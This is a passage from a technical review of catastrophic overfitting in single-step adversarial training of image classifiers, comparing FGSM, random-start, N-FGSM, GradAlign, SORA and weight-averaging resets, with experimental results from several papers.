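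Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case in a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the two attacks had been almost equally strong, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM.

FGSM accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) trained networks for 200 epochs with the random-start recipe. After training, the networks correctly classified an average of 84.5% of clean test images, 95.1% of images altered by FGSM and 0.1% of images altered by PGD-50-10. The FGSM step raised their accuracy, which is possible because the attack uses the correct label to compute the step, so the alteration can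 reveal the label.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, point out that the jump in accuracy under FGSM appears on both training and test images, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network does well on training images and badly on new ones. They describe the problem as overfitting to the weaker attack.

### Gradient alignment

A one-step attack relies on the gradient at its starting point to describe the loss across the whole allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion test this by adding random noise η to an image, up to ε in each value, and comparing the input gradients with and without the noise. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the two:

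$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\bigr)\right]$$

An alignment of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction, and a value near 0 means the two gradients are almost perpendicular. In the run above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time.

To find out what makes the loss nonlinear, the researchers trained a much smaller network, with one convolutional layer of four filters, at a budget of 10/255. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. This network also collapsed, and one of its filters had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. On clean images, the filter's outputs were mostly negative, and the network sets negative outputs to zero. Adding noise made nearly half of the outputs positive, so the gradient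 ran through different parts of the network. When the researchers set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

That experiment is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it changes one part of the network and observes the effect. It shows what made the loss nonlinear in that network, but not why the filter developed during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

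### Mistakes at shorter steps

Kim and colleagues took the images that a network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tried 100 shorter steps in the same direction. Their measure, distortion, is the share of these images that the network misclassifies after at least one of the shorter steps. For those images, the attack's path crosses a decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another, before the full step ends.

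In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. It vanished between epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. Distortion then came back, and robustness disappeared again and did not recover. Because distortion tracked robustness through several changes, it is a more convincing measure than if it had changed only once.

The result was different on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. One network collapsed at epoch 67 even though its training penalized low gradient alignment. By epoch 89 its distortion had fallen to 0%, yet its accuracy under PGD-7 was still close to zero. This may be because distortion counts only images that the network classifies correctly after the full FGSM step. By the end of training, networks of this kind classified just 3.8% of test images correctly under FGSM, which left few images on which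 distortion could appear.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli checked the order of events in a network trained with plain FGSM. They resumed training one epoch before the collapse and evaluated the network as the batches went by:

- Up to batch 140 the network was robust, and longer FGSM steps did more harm than shorter ones.
- Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero. FGSM steps of every length lost their effect.
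- After batch 392, FGSM steps of a fifth of the full length began to do more harm than full steps, and the input gradient grew quickly.

In this run, the new boundary formed only after robustness was lost. In Kim and colleagues' batch-by-batch plot, distortion rises as robustness collapses, but they used a random start and measured training images, so both results may be right.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also produced a collapse without any new boundary. They trained a network on a single step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and steps just past it. Robustness declined between about epochs 36 and 65, more slowly than under FGSM. Longer steps stayed more harmful than shorter ones throughout, but DeepFool's steps became too short to fool the network. Such a collapse therefore doesn't require boundary distortion, which may result from using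 a fixed step length.

### Examples whose loss falls

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) counted abnormal adversarial examples, which are those whose loss falls during the attack step. They did this in a random-start run with a large budget of 16/255, and the run collapsed in the ninth epoch.

Before the collapse, the loss was already more curved around the few abnormal examples than around normal ones. At the collapse, the number of abnormal examples rose 19-fold, and an epoch later it was about 66 times its level before the collapse. Over 18 batches in the ninth epoch, PGD accuracy dropped from its peak to nearly 0%, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. The attack step also began to change the logits of abnormal examples far more than before, and one epoch later it did the same to normal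 examples.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a slightly distorted network produces abnormal examples, and that training on them distorts the network further, so it produces more. To test this, they left the abnormal examples out of training, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on these examples therefore speeds up the failure, but something else must be able to cause it.

Lin and colleagues then added a penalty on the number of abnormal examples and on how strongly the network's outputs change on them, which prevented collapse in their experiments. But on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained with this penalty, against 35.54% for their own method, SORA. They used the settings that Lin and colleagues recommend instead of tuning the penalty for PathMNIST, which may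 partly explain the low accuracy. Even so, penalizing abnormal examples with one fixed penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

### Resisting only certain lengths

Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones, which move against the sign of the gradient. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and −6/255 but high at 6/255 and −2/255. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular lengths. They blame training perturbations that are large, fixed in length and too similar to each other.

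The fixed length of one-step perturbations can't be the whole cause of the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with PGD-10 so that every perturbation ended at a corner of the allowed region, with each pixel value changed by exactly 8/255 up or down. Searching for a good corner over several steps was enough to prevent collapse, and the networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

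Training can collapse even when the perturbations are varied. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli changed the random-start method to compute the gradient at one noisy point and start the step from another. The perturbations for a given image varied as much as before, but training collapsed earlier the further apart the two points were. They also stretched random-start perturbations to the L2 length of plain FGSM ones. Training at 8/255 did not collapse when the step size before stretching was at most three quarters of the budget, so L2 length alone doesn't determine the outcome. They concluded that none of the proposed causes they tested fully explained the collapse.

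### An early warning

Teymourian and colleagues also proposed a cheap warning sign, PertAlign. It is the cosine between the input gradient where the attack step begins and the input gradient where it ends. In the four-number example, with curvature −25 for each number, a sign step of 0.1 changes the gradient from (4, −2, 1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −1.5). PertAlign is then 0.16. For a step of 0.02 it is 0.99, because the gradient has barely had room to turn. For small steps of length α in direction v,

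$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_{\perp g}\|_2^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\|g\|_2}$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥g is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient g. The measure detects a gradient that turns. If the gradient shrinks without turning, PertAlign stays at 1.

In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign, Teymourian and colleagues' measure, started to fall at batch 3775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825. That lead of about 50 batches is short, but an algorithm that checks every batch can use it. The share of abnormal examples in each batch changed later than PertAlign, while gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch. PertAlign's advantage over gradient alignment is therefore mainly that, like SORA, it needs almost no extra computation.

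### Following the weights

All of these measures describe the loss around an image, while Chao Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracks how the weights change during training. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255, saving the current weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Each update to the average combines 99.95% of its old value with 0.05% of the current weights.

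Across three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. From the last checkpoint before the collapse to the next, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. This is almost unavoidable over 100 batches, since the newest 100 sets of weights make up only about 5% of the average. Longer training is more informative. In 11 benchmark runs of 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 where the current weights collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse in the other seven. For these comparisons, Pan had to recompute the network's stored statistics of its internal activations for the averaged weights, which otherwise performed no better than chance.

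With more frequent checkpoints, the sudden drop in robustness turned out to take about 75 batches. Before this drop, the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell more gradually, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, starting with those whose correct class had only a small lead over the others. Images failed in a partly similar order in a second, independently trained network (a rank correlation of 0.48).

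After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a weak attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, rose to 86%, even though PGD-10 defeated the network. This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads an attack to them.

### A flat path to a network without robustness

To test whether training could have detected the change, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

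$$w(t)=\bar{w}+t\,(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At each point, Pan computed fresh attacks and measured both the training objective and PGD-10 accuracy. The experiment used 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path. On the six later paths, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, most steeply between t = 0.6 and t = 0.8. The training objective was no better at the collapsed end than at the robust end.

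Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training objective. If the objective is flat in that direction, its gradient does not move the weights back towards the robust ones, and random variation between batches can move them away.

Two details make "flat" harder to interpret. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to about 0.64. Even predictions that match the smoothed targets exactly have a loss of about 1.4. If the measured objective includes label smoothing, 7.5% of the total is a much larger share of the part that training can reduce. The path also begins at averaged weights, which often have a lower loss than the current weights. A path that ends level with its start could still end at a lower loss than the current weights had just before the collapse.

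Pan's informal argument for why the average resists the drift also has a gap. Fluctuations cancel in the average if the weights stay around a fixed position. But the argument assumes that the current weights move further and further away, and in that case the average eventually follows them.

### Resetting to the average

At the end of each epoch, the algorithm measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best so far, the algorithm replaces the current weights with their average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and resets the weights at most five times. Pan chose 8 points because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse.

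Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that adds two penalties for differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of this coupled method collapsed without resets. None collapsed with resets enabled, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. But only one of these four runs triggered a reset, and one of the two seeds that had collapsed earlier survived without one. A seed fixes a run's random choices, but small code changes can still alter the run. The 50.45% therefore mostly measures the coupled method's accuracy when it doesn't collapse. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

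The separate control experiments say more about the reset itself:

| Training method | Intervention | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Reset after a drop of more than 8 points | 50.61% |
| Coupled | Reset after a drop of more than 10 points | 7.94% |
| Coupled | Reset at epoch 18, whatever the accuracy | 49.99% |
| Coupled | Strong continuous pull towards the average | 8.15% |
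| Plain FGSM | Reset after a drop | 38.34% |
| Plain FGSM | Continuous pull towards the average | 0.00% |

The first three rows come from the same seed. The 10-point threshold did not trigger at the first bad epoch, and by the time it did, the average was already partly degraded. Resetting at a fixed epoch worked nearly as well as resetting after a detected drop, so the reset produced the recovery and detection only determined its timing.

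In plain FGSM training, the averaged weights that the algorithm resets to do not stay robust for long. Pan attributes this to a steady push in one direction, which drags the average along with the current weights. The coupled method's penalties suppress that push. With no limit on resets, the algorithm reset a plain FGSM run 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to a worse average. Its best result, 38.34%, only matched what averaged weights achieve in plain FGSM training without resets.

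### Rival causes and different levels

Studies of why one-step training fails give three explanations: the attack stops working, the loss surface bends, or the weights drift. Much of the disagreement disappears when these are treated as parts of one causal chain. The weights determine the loss surface, which determines whether the gradient at one point is informative about the loss a full step away, and so whether a one-step attack works. An abnormal example is one where the step has overshot a peak in the loss. Boundary distortion and epsilon overfitting are the same bending, observed by varying the length of the step.

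The explanations differ on what moves the weights. Lin and colleagues argue that training drives the collapse, because learning from failed attacks bends the surface further. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* similarly traces the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", ways of resisting the training attack without becoming robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training. In Pan's account, the training objective barely favors or opposes collapse, and the weights drift into it. If training rewarded collapse, the objective should fall on the way there, but it does not fall along Pan's paths. On the other hand, leaving out abnormal examples delays the collapse, which is hard to explain if training on them has no effect. A slow drift could also start the collapse, and training on failed attacks could then speed it up.

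Pan's two main findings also come from different settings. The flat paths come from plain FGSM training, where Pan believes a steady push moves the weights. The successful resets come from the coupled method, where Pan assumes there is no such push. The theory of aimless drift therefore fits the coupled method better than plain FGSM training.

Measurements before and after a collapse can't show whether changes in alignment, distortion or PGD accuracy cause one another, even with a checkpoint every few batches. All three may change because the weights have changed. Which one changes first depends partly on its sensitivity, since the cosine used to measure alignment responds to slight bending of the loss surface, while accuracy changes only when an altered image crosses a decision boundary.

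Interventions help, but each provides only narrow evidence. Zeroing one filter restored alignment in a network with four filters. When Pan undid the most concentrated fifth of the weight change in a collapsed ResNet-18, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network, so the damage in this deep network was widespread. Fully resetting the network to the averaged weights restores robustness, but any of the three explanations would predict this because those weights were already robust. A more direct test would check whether successive weight updates point towards the collapsed network more often than away from it. Pan infers this tendency in plain FGSM training from the falling average, but does not measure it.

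## Experiments that vary the step size of a one-step attack

In the paper that named catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues studied the collapse by training the same network repeatedly and changing only where the attack step started and how long it was. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They then attacked each trained network with PGD-50-10 and averaged the results over three seeds.

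| Start of the step | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The second row comes from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that needs little compute and starts each attack from the perturbation it made for the previous batch. Wong and colleagues suspected that the method worked because the attack started away from the clean image, and that almost any such start would do. The table supports this, since an unrelated batch's perturbation worked nearly as well as random noise.

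In networks trained with a random start and step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, but it ended at 0% with steps longer than 11/255. The best step size is therefore only slightly below those that fail. Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, because the two failed networks in the table still have clean accuracies of 85% and 86%.

Stopping training before the collapse preserves some of the robustness. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This gave 38.86% robust accuracy for the full step from the clean image and 40.38% for the 16/255 step with a random start. Clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases, so early stopping is a poor substitute for a step size that avoids the collapse.

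### Why a random start might help

Wong and colleagues thought that training examples need to cover the whole allowed region. A full step from the clean image moves almost every pixel value by exactly 8 levels, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A 16/255 step from a random point has the same effect, because clipping leaves every value 8 levels from its original.

An experiment on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 varied an older random-start method by Tramèr and colleagues. That method moves each pixel value up or down by half the budget, then takes a step of half the budget, so each value ends up either unchanged or at the limit. Over ten seeds, its robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Spreading the noise evenly over the whole budget raised the average to 72.92%. Taking a full step as well raised it to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation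 to 0.75 points. A full step with the old noise gave only 26.53%, so the longer step helped only in combination with the wider noise.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their rival explanation, that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, by dropping the noise and cutting the step to 7/255. They trained each version with five seeds and early stopping:

| Training attack | Robust accuracy |
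|---|---|
| 8/255 step, no noise | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| 7/255 step, no noise | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| 10/255 step, random start | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

Shortening the step by one level, to 7/255, gave nearly all the benefit of the random start. But because all three versions used early stopping, the experiment doesn't show that a 7/255 step prevents collapse. In the same paper, plain FGSM training without early stopping worked only up to a budget of 6/255. Training with a 7/255 step is the same procedure whether the budget is 7/255 or 8/255, so it probably still collapses in some runs without early stopping. The shorter step may have delayed the collapse until the network had become more robust.

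Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner experiment is stronger evidence against the coverage explanation, because PGD examples with every change at the maximum size trained equally robust networks. However, these examples came from a ten-step search, so coverage could still matter in a one-step attack.

### Where the random start fails

The random start lets one-step training handle only slightly larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, 1.25 times the budget. They trained robust CIFAR-10 networks at budgets up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was already 0% at 8/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255 was 22.24%, well below the 30.65% from training with PGD-10.

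The length explanation predicts this kind of failure. The random start shortens the perturbation by about 11% at any budget, so a large enough budget still produces a long perturbation. But the explanation predicts the wrong limit. With a random start and a budget of 9/255, the typical change per pixel value is 8.0 levels, the same as for a plain 8/255 step. Only the plain step collapses, so the noise must do more than shorten the perturbation.

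### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, tested this with a method that makes the perturbation longer. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise η to the image, computes the gradient there and takes one sign step:

$$x' = x + \eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\bigr),\qquad \eta_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-k,k)$$

By default, N-FGSM sets the noise limit k to twice the budget and the step size α to the budget, and it doesn't clip the total change to the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the noise can move a pixel value by up to 16 levels and the step by another 8. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noisy image as a new training image and the step as an attack on it, so they see no reason to keep the result close to the original.

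N-FGSM typically changes each pixel value by √(k²/3 + α²), or 12.2 levels at the default settings, which is much more than the 8 levels of plain FGSM. It still did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any budget up to 24/255. Its robust accuracy was 48.12% at 8/255 and 27.67% at 16/255.

De Jorge and colleagues then varied the noise and the step separately. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255, averaged over three seeds:

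| Noise in each value | 6/255 step | 8/255 step | 10/255 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4/255 | 85.5% / 44.1% | 81.5% / 47.9% | 82.8% / 0.0% |
| Up to 8/255 | 85.0% / 44.4% | 81.6% / 48.2% | 77.3% / 49.7% |
| Up to 16/255 | 84.5% / 44.4% | 80.6% / 48.1% | 76.5% / 49.8% |

As long as training does not collapse, robust accuracy depends almost entirely on the step size. Lengthening the step from 6/255 to 10/255 raises robust accuracy by more than 5 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 8. Quadrupling the noise changes robust accuracy by less than half a point, but the amount of noise determines whether the longest step works. The shape of the noise matters little, since Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly the same results. Training on noise alone gave no useful protection against larger attacks.

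The same experiments also show the effect of clipping. The random-start recipe of Wong and colleagues uses noise of up to 8/255 and a 10/255 step, like the middle row of the last column, but clips the result to the budget. De Jorge and colleagues trained with this recipe and got 84.1% clean accuracy and 46.1% robust accuracy. Removing the clipping raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points. Clipping cancels part of the adversarial step whenever the noise has already moved a pixel value in the same direction.

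### What remains of the length explanation

N-FGSM rules out the simple claim that longer perturbations cause collapse, and the older MNIST experiment supports the same conclusion. Before clipping to valid pixel values, the unreliable method of Tramèr and colleagues typically changes each value by 0.71 of the budget, while the reliable version changes it by 0.82. The longer perturbations therefore trained the more robust networks.

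The experiments still support the narrower claim that, for a given amount of noise, training fails once the step is too long. On CIFAR-10, the limit is between 6/255 and 8/255 without noise, and between 8/255 and 10/255 with unclipped noise of up to 4/255. With noise of up to 8/255, training works with a 10/255 step but collapses with a 12/255 step. In this network, each additional 4/255 of noise allowed a step about 2/255 longer.

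A one-step attack assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant from the point where the attack computes it to the end of the step. At a budget of 8/255, this distance is 8 levels per value in both N-FGSM and plain FGSM. The extra length in N-FGSM comes from noise added before the attack computes the gradient, so it doesn't make the linear approximation less accurate. The noise must instead affect the network that training produces. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found it smooth after N-FGSM training but badly distorted after plain FGSM training. They suggest that strong noise implicitly penalizes sharp changes in the loss, which is plausible, though the plots alone don't establish it.

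The limits themselves don't carry over to other networks or datasets. In VGG-16, an older network design, plain FGSM training reached 44.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, two groups even obtained opposite results:

| Training attack | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no noise | 20.6% | 0.08% |
| FGSM, random start | 0.1% | 16.49% |

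Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on small images first and larger ones later, while de Jorge and colleagues did not resize the images. That difference may explain the reversal, but it may also be due to chance, because neither group reports repeated runs. N-FGSM reached 17.12% on the same task with a step of only 4/255 and a learning-rate schedule that didn't help the other two methods.

### Choosing a step for each image

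A fixed step length can be right for one image and too long for another, so Kim and colleagues choose the length separately for each image. Their method computes a random-start FGSM step, divides it into equal parts and runs the network at the end of each part. It then trains on the shortest perturbation that causes a mistake, or on the full step if none does.

With a 10/255 step split into three parts, for example, the method checks changes of about 3.3, 6.7 and 10 levels. If the network classifies the image correctly after the full step but misclassifies it at 3.3 levels, the network trains on the shorter change. This targets boundary distortion directly, since the network can no longer lower its training loss by resisting the full step alone. The additional checks need only forward passes, and by de Jorge and colleagues' count, training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as plain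 FGSM training.

A drawback of the rule is that once a short perturbation fools the network, training never uses a longer, more harmful one. An image that the network already misclassifies gets no perturbation at all. This may explain why de Jorge and colleagues measured high clean accuracy (89.02%) but low robust accuracy (33.01%) when they trained with the method at 8/255. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 1.88%. Checking twice as many points as Kim and colleagues tested did not prevent collapse at large budgets.

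De Jorge and colleagues compared Kim and colleagues' search for the shortest successful perturbation with a much simpler baseline, which multiplies the random-start perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1. The baseline avoided collapse at every budget they tested and was more robust than the search on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Varying the length was therefore useful, even when it was chosen at random.

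ATAS, introduced by Huang and colleagues in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), uses the size of the input gradient instead. Teymourian and colleagues describe the rule as follows. For each image, ATAS keeps a running average v of the squared L2 norm of the gradient, and sets the step size to

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v}}$$

With the recommended constants, c = 0.01 and γ = 2cε, images with steeper gradients get shorter steps. The step is close to twice the budget when the gradient is tiny, equal to the budget when √v is 0.01, and half the budget when √v is 0.03.

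ATAS shortens the step when the input gradient is large. Using a large gradient as a warning sign is reasonable, because input gradients grow sharply during a collapse. In one run, Kim and colleagues measured a roughly 35-fold increase in the gradient's squared norm. But the loss can be steep without being curved, and ATAS then shortens the step even though a long one would be safe. In the quadratic approximation, the best step length is the slope divided by the curvature, so a steeper slope calls for a longer step unless the curvature rises at least as fast.

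Adaptive similarity step size, a 2025 method by J.-C. Zhao, Ding and colleagues, sets each image's step size according to how similar the initial noise is to the gradient direction. Two images with the same noise limit and step size can end up with perturbations of different lengths, because noise that points along the gradient adds to the step, while noise in the opposite direction cancels part of it.

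### Choosing a step for each batch

SORA (Teymourian et al., ICML 2026) sets the step size for each batch using curvature estimated on earlier batches. Like N-FGSM, it doesn't clip the total perturbation to fit the budget.

The difference from earlier methods was largest on PathMNIST, the set of tissue images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained at 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

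| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, N-FGSM lost almost all of its robustness at the settings that work on CIFAR-10. SORA used the same settings on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for several competing methods. For some they found none that worked well on PathMNIST, and for others the settings that worked there greatly reduced accuracy on datasets such as CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that a fixed combination of noise and step size may not transfer to a new dataset, but weaker evidence about what each method could achieve if tuned for PathMNIST alone.

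To find out which parts of SORA matter, Teymourian and colleagues changed them one at a time on PathMNIST:

| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| No random step length for each value | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| Clamped step size | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| No curvature-based step size | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

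The curvature rule contributes most. Without it, accuracy falls under both FGSM and PGD, whereas in a typical collapse accuracy under FGSM stays high. Drawing a random step length for each pixel value adds only 0.2 points, although Teymourian and colleagues consider varied perturbations important for preventing collapse. The version without these random lengths still has a random start and a step that changes between batches, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from other kinds of variation.

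These PGD-10 figures also overstate robustness. The complete method scores 45.56% under PGD-10 but 35.54% under AutoAttack, a gap of 10 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite 2 to 3 points as common for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's curvature rule chose the maximum step of 16/255 throughout training, apart from a few early batches. Each pixel value then moved by a random amount between 0 and 16 levels, or 8 on average, after initial noise of up to 8 levels. If the noise and the step are independent, the typical total change is about 10.3 levels, which is between those of plain FGSM and N-FGSM. SORA's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence for unclipped, randomised steps. Testing whether adapting to curvature helps requires datasets like PathMNIST.

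### Keeping the full step and penalising curvature

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, leaves the attack unchanged. It takes a full FGSM step from the clean image but adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\Bigl[1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is random noise within the budget, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty favours networks whose loss is nearly linear around each image, as a full FGSM step requires.

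With this penalty, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.58% at a budget of 8/255 and 28.88% at 16/255. Plain FGSM training with the same step lengths ended at 0.02% and 0.00%. Training with the penalty did not collapse even at 32/255, though clean accuracy was only 23%. These results are the clearest evidence that a long step doesn't cause collapse by itself, because the same step, without noise or shortening, trains a robust network when the penalty keeps the loss surface from bending.

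Penalties that also depend on the size of the gradient did worse than GradAlign at large budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with two of them. One penalises the squared L2 norm of the input gradient, and the other, CURE, penalises the squared difference between the gradients at the clean and altered images. At 8/255, both came within a point of GradAlign. At 16/255, CURE reached 25.38%, while the norm penalty averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so some of its runs probably collapsed.

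GradAlign's main disadvantage is that training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Its penalty contains input gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient calculation (double backpropagation). N-FGSM and SORA add almost no training time.

The penalty's strength, λ, also has to be tuned. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, values from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% robust accuracy, but smaller values let some runs collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that 0.2, the recommended value for 8/255, did not prevent collapse in a longer training run, and they had to raise it to about 0.63. With a wider network on SVHN, they could not find a competitive setting for budgets of 6/255 and above. N-FGSM also had to be adjusted for the wider network, with more noise for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a shorter step for SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

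De Jorge and colleagues also compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and a new training run for each budget. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-50-10:

| Training method | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' search | 49.0% | 33.0% | 24.4% | 13.1% | 1.9% |
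| GradAlign | 56.3% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 56.6% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% |

At 6/255, plain FGSM does as well as the methods designed to prevent collapse, and the random start slightly lowers robust accuracy. From 10/255 up, only GradAlign and N-FGSM keep most of their robustness. They stay within 2 points of each other, even though GradAlign penalises curvature and N-FGSM only adds noise.

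## Comparisons of one-step and multi-step training

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM and GradAlign train networks that are 2 to 3 points less robust than those trained with PGD-10. Closing that gap with ten-step training takes eleven backward passes per batch, counting the one that updates the weights, compared with two for one-step training.

### Why multi-step training became the standard

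In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, on unaltered images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples made with seven steps of 2/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-7 | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM training left the network slightly less robust to PGD than ordinary training did. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking, in which FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that a network can learn to recognise them. They added that FGSM should be adequate at small budgets, where the loss is often close to linear. De Jorge and colleagues' results at a budget of 6/255 support this.

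For MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01, which add up to 0.4. The trained network classified 89.3% of test digits correctly under an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They saw no need for several restarts per image during training, since each image gets a new random start in every epoch.

PGD training failed in a different way with very small networks, which ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. A stronger training attack therefore needs a larger network, which adds to the computation required.

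### Free training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed most of the extra cost by using each backward pass twice. Their method works on one batch of images as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation to the images and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the images.
3. Update the weights.
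4. Move every value of the perturbation by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip it to the budget.
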